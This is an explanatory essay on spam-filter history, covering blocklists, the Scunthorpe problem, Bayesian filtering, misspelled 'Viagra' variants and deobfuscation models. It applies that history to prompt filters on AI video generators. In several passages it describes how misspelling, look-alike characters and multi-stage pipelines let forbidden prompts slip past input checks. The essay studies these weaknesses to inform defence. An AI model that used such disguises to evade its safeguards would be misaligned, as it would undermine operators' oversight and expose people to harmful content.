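# Misspelled and translated prompts: what the history of spam filtering predicts for AI video generators

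## How filters work and how their errors are counted

A content filter is a program that automatically decides whether a message or request may go through. Email providers have used such filters since the 1990s to keep spam, or unwanted bulk mail, out of inboxes. Spammers learned early to disguise the words that filters looked for, often just by misspelling them, and the filters also blocked a fair amount of innocent mail. Companies that offer image and video generators, which make a picture or clip from a written description (the prompt), now filter both the prompts and the results, and they have run into the same two problems.

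### Blocklists and classifiers

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases any one of which is enough for the filter to refuse a message or prompt. The filter can compare whole words, or it can look for a listed string anywhere in the text, even inside longer words, which is called substring matching. Substring matching still works when someone adds letters to the end of a listed word, but it also flags harmless words that happen to contain the string, an error known as the Scunthorpe problem after the English town. A blocklist takes little computation and is easy to inspect, since anyone can look up which entry caused a refusal, but it can't score how suspicious a text is.

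A classifier is a program trained on examples to score how likely a text, image or video is to break a rule. The easiest classifiers to picture are the statistical email filters of the 2000s. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, describes how they are trained. The program splits each message into tokens (here, words) and counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contain each token. It then scores a new message from its tokens' combined counts and compares the score with a threshold fixed in advance. A word that appears mostly in spam raises the score, and ordinary words around it can lower it again. Newer filters often use a guard model, a language model trained to detect text that breaks a safety policy, which can take account of the meaning of a whole sentence.

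Cormack's survey *Email Spam Filtering* (2006) calls a filter that returns only yes or no a hard classifier and one that returns a score a soft classifier. Setting a threshold on the score turns a soft classifier into a hard one. SpamAssassin, a free email filter, combines handwritten rules with scoring. People write many of its rules by hand, as they would a blocklist, but each rule carries a number of points. The program adds up the points of every rule that applies and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default (Apache SpamAssassin, *Adjusting Rule Scores*).

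### Misses, false blocks and the threshold

A filter can let forbidden content through, which is a miss (a false negative), or refuse harmless content, which is a false block (a false positive). Engineers divide the misses by the number of forbidden messages and the false blocks by the number of harmless ones. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* gives an example with 1,000 spam messages and 1,500 legitimate ones. If 30 of the spam messages get through, the miss rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. If the filter flags 2 of the legitimate messages, the false-block rate is 2/1,500, or about 0.13%.

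The catch rate, *r*, is the share of forbidden content that the filter blocks, or one minus the miss rate. The false-block rate, *f*, is the share of harmless content that the filter blocks. In the example, *r* is 0.97 and *f* is 0.0013. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports *r* and 1 − *f* for its video generator's safeguards, as the share of unsafe content they blocked and the share of benign content they let through.

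If someone running SpamAssassin raises the threshold from 5.0 to 8.0, messages that score between 5 and 8 are delivered instead of flagged. The filter now misses the spam among them and no longer falsely blocks the legitimate mail, so *r* and *f* both fall. Lowering the threshold makes both rise. The classifier ranks messages from least to most suspicious, and the threshold only sets the cutoff.

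A classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of *r* and *f* that the classifier can reach. If one filter's curve lies entirely above another's, that filter is better at any setting. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false blocks the operator will accept. Cormack explains that the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, and he gives typical values of 0.999 or more for spam filters. Getting above the curve takes a better classifier, because changing the threshold only moves a filter along its existing curve.

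Setting the threshold requires judging how bad each kind of error is, and developers of email filters have strongly preferred missing spam to blocking legitimate messages. The blog jmason.ie (2008), by one of SpamAssassin's developers, explains that the default of 5.0 is well away from the point where the two error rates are equal, because the developers considered false blocks much more dangerous than missed spam. In test results that Apache SpamAssassin published for that threshold, the filter flagged 9 of 29,452 legitimate messages (0.03%) and missed 688 of 27,908 spam messages (2.47%), a rate about eighty times higher. Even so, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, the manual page for its settings, describes 5.0 as "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. For anyone who wants a lower threshold, the project's setup advice recommends reducing it by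 0.1 at a time to avoid a sudden increase in false blocks.

These rates weight every message equally, which is a weakness. Cormack points out that someone who expects an electronic ticket will notice if it is missing and look for it, whereas a delay in a spouse's message to come home right away could do serious harm. Letting through a virus or a fraudulent message can also do more harm than blocking a legitimate one. Cormack estimates that people significantly disagree about whether a message is spam for perhaps 3% of messages. That is a hundred times the false-block rate in SpamAssassin's results, so a very small *f* depends a good deal on who labelled the test mail.

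### How often a block is right

The share of the filter's blocks that are correct depends on the base rate, *p*, as well as on *r* and *f*. The base rate is the share of all messages or prompts that break the rule.

Suppose *N* messages arrive. Of these, *pN* break the rule, and the filter blocks *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and the filter blocks *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct blocks by all the blocks, the *N* cancels, and the share of blocks that are correct is

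*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of eleven email filters for the security publication Virus Bulletin. One of them, Rspamd Premium, caught 92.96% of the spam and blocked 2 of 1,177 legitimate messages, or 0.17%. The security company Kaspersky (2026) puts spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. At these rates, out of 10,000 emails, the filter would block 4,182 of the 4,499 spam messages and about 9 of the 5,501 legitimate ones, so 99.8% of its blocks would be correct. In the mid-2000s, when spam was by Cormack's account the "vast majority" of email, that share would have been higher. If spam made up 90% of email (a round number for illustration), it would be 99.98%.

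Suppose the same filter, with the same *r* and *f*, enforces a rule that one message in a hundred breaks. Of 10,000 messages, 100 break the rule, and the filter stops 93 of them. It also stops about 17 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so 93 of about 110 blocks are correct, or 85%.

Written as odds, the formula gives the ratio of correct blocks to false ones as (*r*/*f*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*)). The first factor depends on the filter and the second on the traffic. For Rspamd Premium, the first factor is about 547. The second is 0.82 for email and 1/99 under the one-in-a-hundred rule. Halving *f* would double the odds, while raising *r* from 93% to 100% would barely change them.

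The table applies the formula to three sets of measured rates. SpamAssassin's rates come from a separate, much older test, so the table is not a ranking of the products.

| Filter | *r* | *f* | Correct blocks, *p* = 45% | Correct blocks, *p* = 1% | Correct blocks, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin at 5.0 | 97.53% | 0.03% | 99.96% | 97% | 76% |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.96% | 0.17% | 99.8% | 85% | 35% |
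| Rspamd, open-source version | 68.01% | 3.31% | 94% | 17% | 2% |

A filter that looks tolerable on email, where 94% of its blocks are correct, would get five out of six blocks wrong on the rarer rule, as the bottom row shows.

Nine of the eleven filters in the Virus Bulletin test blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages. If a filter's false positive rate *f* is zero, every block is correct, whatever the base rate. But 1,177 messages are too few to show that *f* is zero. A filter with a true *f* of 0.25% would still block no legitimate messages in about one such test in twenty, and on the one-in-a-hundred rule about a fifth of its blocks would be false.

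The base rate of one violating prompt in a hundred is an assumption. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the company's image generator, cautions that its test prompts were designed to provoke violations and do not represent how often such prompts arise in real use. It gives no figure for that rate, which will also differ from rule to rule.

Someone with a harmless message faces the same 0.17% risk of being blocked by Rspamd Premium at any base rate, so a low share of correct blocks does not mean that the filter turns away many innocent people. The base rate does change how much a block proves about the person who was blocked. With email, an operator can treat a blocked message as spam and almost never be wrong. With the rarer rule, an operator who treated every block as an offence would accuse an innocent person about once in every six or seven blocks. This matters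 for video generators because Runway, which makes them, automatically suspends users who repeatedly trigger its moderation systems, though people review appeals.

### The path of a video request

An email filter examines only a message that already exists. A video request changes form several times before it becomes a video, and a filter can check it at each stage.

1. The user submits a prompt, sometimes with an image or a clip attached. An input check, meaning a filter that runs before generation begins, can be a blocklist, a classifier or a guard model.
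2. In some systems a language model rewrites the prompt, usually expanding a short line into a fuller description. A check can run on the new text as well as on the original.
3. A text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that steer the video. It first cuts the text into tokens, which at this stage are often pieces of words. Developers can train a classifier on the encoder's numbers instead of on the words.
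4. The generator makes the video. Many current models start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the encoder's numbers steering each step. A check can examine partly finished frames.
5. The finished video comes out, often with sound. An output check can examine the frames and a transcript of the speech before the user sees anything.

Companies combine these filters. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway handles ordinary requests. It scans the prompt and any attachment, generates the video, and scans the result before showing it. That order doesn't work for live streaming, because the user watches frames before the video is complete. Runway therefore sends frames to a classifier during the stream and stops the stream if the classifier finds a problem. Each review takes under half a second on average. The company still scans the whole video before anyone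 can download it, since a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context. OpenAI's image generator runs two checks before generating an image. A language model judges the request before it reaches the image system, and a second model examines the input text and images. The second model also examines the finished picture.

Adding a second check catches more forbidden content but also blocks more harmless content. Suppose a request has to pass two checks, each with *r* of 90% and *f* of 1%, and their errors are independent. Forbidden content gets through only if both checks miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the combined *r* is 99%. Harmless content has two chances of being blocked, so the combined *f* is nearly 2%. If one request in a hundred breaks the rule, the formula gives a share of correct blocks of 48% with one check and 33% with two. Assuming independence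 is generous for two checks on the same text, because both are likely to miss the same disguised word. An output check examines the picture, so it does not depend on the spelling.

Disguise works differently in email than in generation. Obfuscation means altering the form of a word so that a filter misses it while the intended reader still understands it. This lowers *r*, and a catch rate measured on last year's spam can be badly out of date once senders change their spelling. In email the intended reader is a person. Karlberger and colleagues describe attacks on filters as attempts to keep a message visible to humans and obscured to the filter. People are very good at reading disguised words, and usually recognize a word even when a digit replaces a letter.

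Once a disguised word in a video prompt gets past the input check, it goes to a language model or straight to the text encoder, not to a human reader. It helps the sender only if that program still connects it with the forbidden thing. That depends on how the encoder splits and represents misspelled words, which researchers can measure. Spammers spent years finding disguises that a filter would miss and a person could still read, but it is unclear how much of what they found applies when a second program has to recognize the word.

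## Word lists in email and the Scunthorpe problem, 1996–2003

Each entry in a blocklist is a rule to reject any message that contains a particular string. Such rules work on any text, and companies have used them on sign-up forms, search engines and social networks as well as mail servers. The trouble is that the simplest way to program the check is substring matching, which also finds the string inside longer words.

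### From "specialist" to whole words

Suppose the list has one entry, "cialis", the name of an erectile dysfunction drug that spammers often advertised, and someone signs an email "heart specialist". The program usually converts the message to lowercase first, so that the entry also matches "Cialis" and "CIALIS". It then compares the entry with the first six characters of the message and, if they differ, moves along one character and tries again. In "specialist", it tries "specia", "pecial" and "eciali" before it reaches "cialis" and rejects the message. It ignores the letters on either side because it treats the message as one long row of characters and doesn't divide it into words.

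"Socialism" also contains "cialis", and *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) mentions a conservative blogger who had trouble with the word. Short entries cause more false matches than long ones. The three-letter entry "sex", for example, matches Sussex, Essex and Middlesex.

The usual repair is whole-word matching, in which the program also checks the characters just before and after the six letters and ignores the match if either is a letter. In "specialist" those characters are "e" and "t", so the doctor's email goes through. The program still catches "cialis for sale" because the word has only spaces or the edge of the message around it. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, a linguistics blog post about rude place names, calls substring searching much more dangerous than whole-word matching.

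Whole-word matching, however, requires a separate list entry for every plural and other form of a word. It also misses words written without spaces between them, as in web addresses, user names, hashtags, and ordinary Chinese and Thai text. A sender can evade both whole-word and substring matching by changing one letter, so filter developers later widened their rules to catch disguised spellings.

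Whole-word matching also doesn't help when the listed word appears on its own but has an innocent meaning. In 2008 a filter at OneNewsNow, a news site run by the American Family Association, changed "gay" to "homosexual" in stories from the Associated Press. Smith quotes a report on the sprinter Tyson Gay in which the filter had changed his surname to "Homosexual".

| Text | Listed string | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
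|---|---|---|---|
| heart specialist | cialis | false block | lets it through |
| cialis for sale | cialis | blocks it | blocks it |
| cheapcialisonline | cialis | blocks it | miss |
| Tyson Gay | gay | false match | false match |

### What happened at AOL in 1996

The Scunthorpe problem is named after an industrial town in the north of England, and the company involved was America Online (AOL), then one of the largest internet providers. The story is thirty years old and has changed as people have retold it. An early record is an item in the 25 April 1996 issue of the RISKS Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computers that Peter Neumann moderated for the Association for Computing Machinery.

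According to that item, Doug Blackie tried to register with AOL, but the registration program rejected the combination of his surname and his home town, Scunthorpe. After several discussions with AOL staff in Dublin, he found that he could register if he spelled the town "Sconthorpe". He had not changed his surname, so the town's name must have triggered the rejection, and the new spelling broke up a four-letter obscenity in it. According to Neumann's summary, AOL then announced that the town would be known as Sconthorpe from then on.

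Neumann was condensing a longer message. Blackie's account had appeared on 11 April in another online newsletter, the Computer underground Digest, together with a Scunthorpe Evening Telegraph article of 9 April. Neumann's item is therefore second-hand, but it dates from the same month as the newspaper story and gives the paper's issue number.

Later versions of the story involve more people. The New Daily (2018), an Australian news site, reports that "many" citizens of the town failed to get accounts, and Smith writes of residents who could not get online. In Language Log's version, AOL subscribers in Scunthorpe lost access to the web for a while. That is a different event, since Blackie was not yet a subscriber and his problem was with a form. The 1996 item documents only one man's case. Other residents who typed the same thing into the form would presumably have had the same result, because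 the rule was fixed, but the item gives no count of them and mentions no loss of service.

The ending has changed too. The New Daily says AOL solved the problem by renaming the town on its servers. Smith, working from an online copy of the Evening Telegraph article, quotes an AOL spokeswoman who said the company had renamed the town to avoid giving offence, but that technicians in Britain and America were working to unblock the real name. By her account the new spelling was temporary, which Neumann's summary also leaves out.

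Contrary to Smith's account, the AOL case was not how people discovered the problem. The same issue of the RISKS Digest cites two earlier cases from the digest, which were side effects of filtering the word "couples" and the string "xxx". The second involved a program called SurfWatch. The AOL case also didn't involve email. It probably became the standard example because it is so easy to retell, with a real town, a large company and a ridiculous remedy.

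### The readers' objections

Some of the jokes that the digest's readers made about the remedy were good technical criticism. Flavian Wallis wrote in the RISKS Digest of 29 April that replacing the "u" with an "o" had only turned an English vulgarity into its French equivalent. Jack Campin added that the "am" in "America" means the same thing in Turkish, so AOL might need a new name for itself. Both had noticed that the program applies a list of strings from one language to text in every language. Adding the French and Turkish words to the list would make the problem much worse, because "am" would match a large share of English sentences, including any that contain the word "example".

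Another reader suggested that people encrypt their mail with the program PGP so that such filters could not read it. Peter Miller answered in the RISKS Digest of 7 May that this would not work either, because encrypted text looks like random characters, which will sometimes spell the forbidden word.

It is easy to estimate how often. Encrypted messages and attachments usually travel through email as text made from an alphabet of 64 characters: the capital letters, the small letters, ten digits and two signs. If the filter ignores the difference between capitals and small letters, two of the 64 characters will match each letter of the entry. For a four-letter entry, the chance of a match at any given position is therefore

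(2/64)⁴ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. A file that takes up 100,000 characters has about 100,000 positions where a match could start, so the chance of at least one match is about 9%. Each further letter in the entry divides the chance at each position by 32. For the six letters of "cialis", only about one such file in 10,700 would match by accident. A filter that searched attachments as if they were prose would thus reject about one in eleven files of this size for a four-letter word that nobody wrote.

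Miller also mentioned rot13, a toy cipher popular on early discussion boards, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Because the shift is fixed, its accidental matches are predictable. For example, it always turns the "phag" in "sarcophagus" into the four letters that AOL's form refused.

### The UK Parliament in 2003

According to a widely repeated account, in 2003 the UK Parliament's email filter blocked messages about a sexual offences bill and messages in Welsh. The evidence for this account is weaker than for the AOL incident, which was recorded in the month it happened. Blocking both kinds of message is consistent with how word lists behave, though the two would be different errors.

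Whole-word matching would still have blocked the messages, because "sexual" in the name of a bill is a whole word with its ordinary meaning. In many offices a message containing that word might well be junk, and a list written for those offices would work tolerably well. Legislators debating sexual offences need the word for their work, so during the debate the same entry would have a far higher false-block rate than it had the month before, even though the filter had not changed.

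Messages in Welsh would run into the difficulty that Wallis and Campin had described, because letter sequences that are harmless in Welsh can match entries on an English word list. Whole-word matching would prevent some of these false matches, but not those where a complete Welsh word is spelled the same as a rude English one.

### Later cases

By the mid-2000s, email filters could weigh a suspicious word against the rest of the message, but the Scunthorpe problem kept coming back, often in new products. Smith reports that in 2004 the Horniman Museum in London had trouble with its email because its own spam filter matched the name to "horny man". Plain substring matching could not have made that match, because "Horniman" does not contain "horny". The rule must have allowed for variant spellings, so this looks like an early false positive caused by trying to catch misspelled spam.

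In April 2016 a band could post on Facebook about its concert in Scunthorpe but couldn't pay to promote the post. Kelly Strain of Inversoft, which had an interest in the matter because it sold a profanity filter, blamed a very broad algorithm on the advertising side. If that is right, Facebook's filter for ordinary posts could handle the town's name but its advertising filter could not, twenty years after AOL's filter had blocked it.

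In May 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, dominated British political news for almost a week, but his full name never appeared in Twitter's list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes the Guardian's report that Twitter's anti-pornography filter had kept it out and that misspellings such as #cummnings, #dominiccummigs and #sackcummimgs had trended instead.

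The filter's entry was probably "cumming", which the correct spelling contains and those three misspellings do not. An entry of only the surname's first three or four letters would have caught the misspellings too, since all three contain those letters. The program evidently looked for the entry inside other words, because otherwise it would have passed both the surname and the hashtag. Whoever typed #dominiccummigs got past the filter by accident, with the same kind of small misspelling that spammers had for years made on purpose.

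Matching only whole words would have let Cummings's name through, but hashtags have no spaces, so Twitter would have missed every obscenity that users joined to another word. Web addresses also have no spaces and present the same choice. Language Log reported a 2008 complaint from someone at Nipissing University in Canada that some websites rejected the university's domain name.

A few months after the Cummings episode, subscribers to a mailing list of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, held a discussion under the subject line "Found the bug - a word to avoid". The word was apparently "hook-up", which had kept messages from reaching the list. Engineers use it to mean a connection, and again the blocked term was a whole word, or at least a whole phrase. Carpenter (2020), in *Found the bug*, calls it only "the H-word", and opened by wondering whether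 a message containing the name Scunthorpe would get through.

### Who gets blocked, and who finds out

A word list blocks the same people every time, because their names or addresses contain the wrong letters, whereas a typical spam filter's false blocks are scattered, so that most users lose a message now and then. Douglas Kuntz, a community leader on AOL, could not use his own surname there. DispatchLIVE (2013), a South African news site, quotes a writer who expected the residents of Penistone in Yorkshire and people called Cockburn to know the problem well. Other people are blocked because of their work, like the heart specialist or the staff of the Horniman Museum, or because they write in a language that the list's compiler didn't have in mind. Rob Kling, commenting on the AOL case in the RISKS Digest, questioned whether it was decent for a company to remove people's identities in the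 name of decency.

An average false-block rate hides this almost completely. Smith gives the population of Scunthorpe as 81,559, or about one in 800 of the roughly 65 million people in the United Kingdom at the time. If a sign-up form refused everyone from Scunthorpe and nobody else, its false-block rate would be 100% for them but only about 0.13% overall, assuming people signed up in proportion to population. That overall rate is slightly better than the 0.17% of Rspamd Premium in the Virus Bulletin test.

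Testing would not reliably reveal it either. That test used 1,177 legitimate messages. A random sample of 1,177 British applicants would include nobody from Scunthorpe a little less than a quarter of the time, and it would miss a surname that one person in 100,000 has about 99% of the time.

That leaves complaints, and whether anyone complains depends a good deal on what the filter does after a match. Blackie saw AOL's form reject his entry and could argue with the staff in Dublin. OneNewsNow published its mistake where any reader could see it. When a mail filter silently deletes a message, the recipient doesn't know it was sent, the sender may think the recipient is rude for not replying, and the operator's records count the deletion as a successful block. The person affected may also find a way around the problem, as Blackie did with his "o", and see no reason to pursue it. Anyone who does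 report the error by email has to include the blocked word, so the filter may well block the report too. Carpenter's opening line was a joke about this.

Operators can fix the errors they hear about by keeping a list of exceptions. When the program finds a match, it looks up the full word around it and lets the message through if that word is on the list, as "Scunthorpe" or "specialist" might be. This works well for a famous town but does little for a rare surname until somebody with that name complains. The next company to write a word list also starts with no exceptions.

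Some operators know about the errors and accept them. In 2004 the technology news site CNET asked Google why SafeSearch, its optional filter for sexual material, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society. Google engineer Matt Cutts replied that people who turn the filter on "are mostly OK with us being on the conservative side". SpamAssassin's developers made the opposite choice for email. Cutts may have been right about what SafeSearch users wanted, but the society lost visitors because of a filter it had not chosen.

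## Misspelled spam against word lists and statistical filters, 2002–2008

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham proposed a filter that, unlike a word list, weighs all the words in a message against each other. He had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. The early rules worked well. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and falsely flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate mail. So he wrote a program that counted words and calculated which ones mattered. Two research groups had published similar filters in 1998, but Graham's essay made the idea popular.

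### Graham's word probabilities

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. His program counts the tokens in each message, including the header lines that record the sender and the route. For each token it calculates *s*, the number of times the token appears in the spam divided by the number of spam messages. It calculates *h* the same way from the legitimate mail, but doubles the count. The token's spam probability is *s* / (*s* + *h*).

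If a word appears 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail, *s* is 0.01 and *h* is 0.0025, which gives a spam probability of 0.80. Graham doubled the legitimate count to make false blocks rarer. Without the doubling, the probability would be 0.89. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. For two tokens with probabilities *a* and *b*, the combined probability is

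*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. If a message contains both and no other evidence, *ab* is 0.9603 and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) is 0.0003, so the result is 0.9997. With fifteen tokens, the program replaces *ab* with the product of all fifteen probabilities, and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) with the product of one minus each probability. It treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

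Words typical of legitimate mail count as much as words typical of spam. "Continuation", a programming term, had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. Combined with "sex", it lowers the result from 0.97 to 0.25, and the message goes through. The Scunthorpe problem mostly disappears because "Sussex" is a separate token with its own probability. Graham also wanted each user's filter to learn from that user's mail, so a legislator's filter would soon treat "sexual" as an ordinary word.

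The formula simplifies by treating words as independent evidence, which "sex" and "sexy" obviously are not. Graham acknowledges in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that it also ignores the base rate, since it assumes that a message is as likely to be spam as not. That assumption did little harm for email in 2002. But if only one message in a hundred were spam, the true probability that the message with both words was spam would be about 97% instead of 99.97%.

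The improved filter in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) falsely blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, and missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in one month. (Programmers call such filters Bayesian, after the rule of probability behind the formula.) Graham didn't trust the 0.06% figure because the sample was so small and he thought he could fix some of the errors. One of the five blocked messages was an email from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The new version distinguished capitals from small letters, which made the email look like a Nigerian scam. All these results come from one programmer's mail, which was full of technical words that spam rarely contains.

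### A word the filter has never seen

A filter like this treats "V1agra", with a digit, as a different token from "Viagra", and has no count for it if it has never appeared before. Graham gave such tokens a spam probability of 0.4, slightly on the innocent side, because the words in spam "tend to be all too familiar".

The table shows how this affects a short message whose other words have a combined probability of 0.9. The probabilities for the two known spellings are from *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003).

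| Word in the message | Its probability | Combined with 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viagra | 0.9848 | 0.998 | blocked |
| V1agra, never seen before | 0.4 | 0.857 | delivered |
| V1agra, already known from spam | 0.9998 | 0.99998 | blocked |

The disguise works at first, but it then makes the spam easier to catch. Legitimate messages sometimes mention Viagra, but hardly anyone writes "V1agra" except to get past a filter. Under the rules Graham had described that January, a token scored 0.9998 if it had appeared only in spam and no more than ten times. He ignored tokens that had appeared fewer than three times, so three appearances in spam were enough to raise a new spelling's score from 0.4 to 0.9998.

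Even the first use of a misspelling often failed. In one spam message that Graham analysed, more than fifteen tokens had the maximum probability, many of them from the headers, so an unseen word at 0.4 would not have been among the fifteen that counted. Splitting a word into separate letters didn't help either, since the letter S alone in a subject line had a spam probability of 0.9427.

Graham noted that the gap between the two spellings was unusually large for him because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra. In most people's mail, the plain word would already score higher. But his argument depends on spammers reusing misspellings. He wrote that a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling. A program could do that by inventing a new one for every message, and the filter would have nothing to learn from.

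### The spellings that spammers used

There were certainly enough spellings to choose from. Brian Hayes looked into the matter in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), starting from a count by Rob Cockerham, who ran a humorous web page on the subject. Cockerham had listed the characters that could stand for each letter: 3 for V, 12 for I, 17 for A, 2 for G and 3 for R. As A occurs twice, that makes

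3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424

spellings by substitution alone. Cockerham also allowed any of 192 characters before, between and after the letters, which took the total to about 6 × 10²⁰. Hayes didn't find that figure credible, because most of the results would be unreadable to people as well as to filters. He thought a million readable spellings was a safe minimum.

Hayes then read about 10,000 of his own spam messages and found 113 spellings, not counting words that senders had broken up with invisible formatting code. He searched for those 113 in all 88,324 spam messages he had received in three years. "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. Only a few spellings appeared just once, though most would have if spammers had been generating a new spelling for each message. Three of these were odd spellings from the same few days in June 2006 that looked like the output of one program. The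 disguised spellings tended to arrive in bunches over a few months and then pause, and Hayes inferred that a few people were sending most of the pill advertisements.

The plain spellings Viagra, viagra and VIAGRA were by far the most common. Hayes's filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder, whichever spelling they used. He was puzzled that anyone would send thousands of undisguised messages if disguise was necessary, or bother with disguise if it wasn't.

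His search looked only for spellings he knew from the first 10,000 messages, so it would have missed any that first appeared in the other 78,000. It also covered only one inbox. Still, it supports Graham on the most important point, because a filter that needs to see a spelling three times has plenty of time to learn one that arrives 400 times.

The security company Sophos gave a very different impression. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos Report Reveals Words That Spammers Most Commonly Try To Disguise*, Sophos found that up to 80% of spam used some trick to hide words, and said the software it was selling could detect more than 5.6 billion disguised forms of "Viagra". The 80% covers every kind of word and includes formatting tricks that Hayes left out, so both findings could be true. The 5.6 billion is the number of forms a rule would match, not the number that spammers sent.

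### Rules that allow for extra letters

Handwritten rules do not learn, so the people who wrote them had to anticipate the misspellings. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) quotes a SpamAssassin rule that looks for "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". The rule produces almost no false blocks, but it misses any misspelling not on its list. Software could write broader rules. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng) reports a test of one such rule generator on twelve disguised words from real spam, in which its rules missed six.

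The obvious way to catch more is to allow other characters between the letters. A rule that allows only spaces and punctuation catches "v-i-a-g-r-a", but even this narrow rule blocks a travel agent's message that says "we fly via Granada", because "via Gra" contains the drug's letters in order. Requiring the match to end at the end of a word would let the travel agent's message through, but it would also let through any message that runs the drug's name into the next word.

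A rule that allows any characters between the letters of a word, including other letters, is hopeless. Hayes searched a dictionary for the shortest entry that would match "Viagra" under such a rule and found "vicar general", a church official. Whole sentences match even more easily. "I have finished the agenda for Friday" contains the six letters in order, as do most long emails. This is a worse form of the Scunthorpe problem, because the letters no longer have to be next to each other.

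### Working out the intended word

Graham had also suggested that, if disguised words ever became a real problem, a filter could remove the spaces and punctuation and use a dictionary to pick out the words. He warned that this would not be easy, since spammers both add and leave out letters. In 2005 Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng, at Stanford University, built a program that used probabilities to work out the disguised words.

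Their model imagines a typist who means to write ordinary words but spoils them along the way. The typist is always at some letter of some dictionary word. From there, one of three things happens:

1. The typist moves on to the next letter and types it, or types something that resembles it, such as "1" for "l".
2. The typist stays at the same letter and types an extra character, as in "mort\*\*\*gage" or "viaaagra".
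3. The typist moves on without typing anything, which leaves a letter out.

Each of these has a probability. The filter sees only the typed characters, and the typist's position in the word is hidden, which is why this type of model is called a hidden Markov model. If *o* is the text that arrived and *x* is a possible intended text, the program looks for the *x* that makes

P(*x*) × P(*o* | *x*)

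as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone would write *x* at all, and the second is the probability that *x* would come out as *o*. Given "mortg3ge", the digit could stand for several vowels, but "mortgege" and "mortgige" aren't in the dictionary, so "mortgage" wins.

For the first factor, Lee and Ng arranged 45,475 dictionary words in a tree, so that "actor" and "action" share the branch "act", and took word frequencies from a large collection of email. For the second, they marked by hand which letter each character stood for in 160 lines of real spam. This sample was too small to count every pairing of character and letter, so they had the program estimate the probabilities from general features, such as whether the two look or sound alike. The program could then treat "<" as a possible "c" even if no spammer in the sample had used it that way.

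The tree has 110,919 positions, and trying every route through it would take far too long. The program instead reads one character at a time and keeps only the most probable route to each position. It still processed only about 10 characters a second, until Lee and Ng made it drop unpromising routes early, which raised the speed to 240. At that speed, a 2,400-character email takes ten seconds, and 10,000 such emails would take one machine about 28 hours. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (Lee, 2007) later reduced the number of positions considerably while keeping accuracy high.

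On new spam, the program correctly restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It did best with inserted characters (96.0%) and worst with substituted ones (90.9%). In an informal test on 60 variants of "Viagra" from Cockerham's page, it restored 59 correctly and turned the other, "viaverga", into "via verge".

The program's mistakes on ordinary words are more worrying. The dictionary lacked many names and rarer words, and the program changed these to words it contained. "Caliphate" became "calibrate", "dieting" became "editing" and "fuki sushi" became "fujitsu hi". Lee and Ng added a second method for unknown words, based on which letters usually follow each other in English. It got 80 of 162 such words right, but accuracy on disguised words fell to 92.0% because the program now sometimes accepted a disguise as a genuine unknown word. They never saw it turn an innocent word into a spam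 word, the error that would cause a false block. But they tested only a few thousand words, so this could still happen to an unusual surname.

Lee and Ng had also hoped that a filter could catch spam by detecting disguised text, without working out what it said. They trained a simple classifier on features such as the number of unknown words and of odd characters inside words, and tested it on equal numbers of disguised and ordinary lines. It classified only 70% of the lines correctly and wrongly flagged 8% of all lines, or about 16% of the ordinary ones. A more elaborate version reached 84% accuracy. Ordinary email is full of typing errors, web addresses, emoticons and signatures, and much of it looks disguised to a program.

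This appears to contradict Graham only because the two methods rely on different evidence. His filter records that the specific word "V1agra" has appeared in spam and not in the user's own mail. Lee and Ng's classifier had to determine whether a line looked strange in general, and many legitimate lines also look strange.

Cleaning up a message before filtering it can also weaken the evidence that it is spam. Restoring "V1agra" to "Viagra" replaces a token that scores 0.9998 with one that scores 0.9848. The filter does better if it also records that it undid a disguise, as Graham had recommended.

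### Look-alike letters

Lee and Ng's program handled 70 characters, all of them on an English keyboard. Unicode, the standard that computers use for the world's writing systems, has many thousands, and some look almost identical. The Cyrillic "а" looks just like the Latin "a", but a computer stores it under a different number. A word list that contains the Latin spelling will not match the same word with one Cyrillic letter, although a human reader sees nothing unusual.

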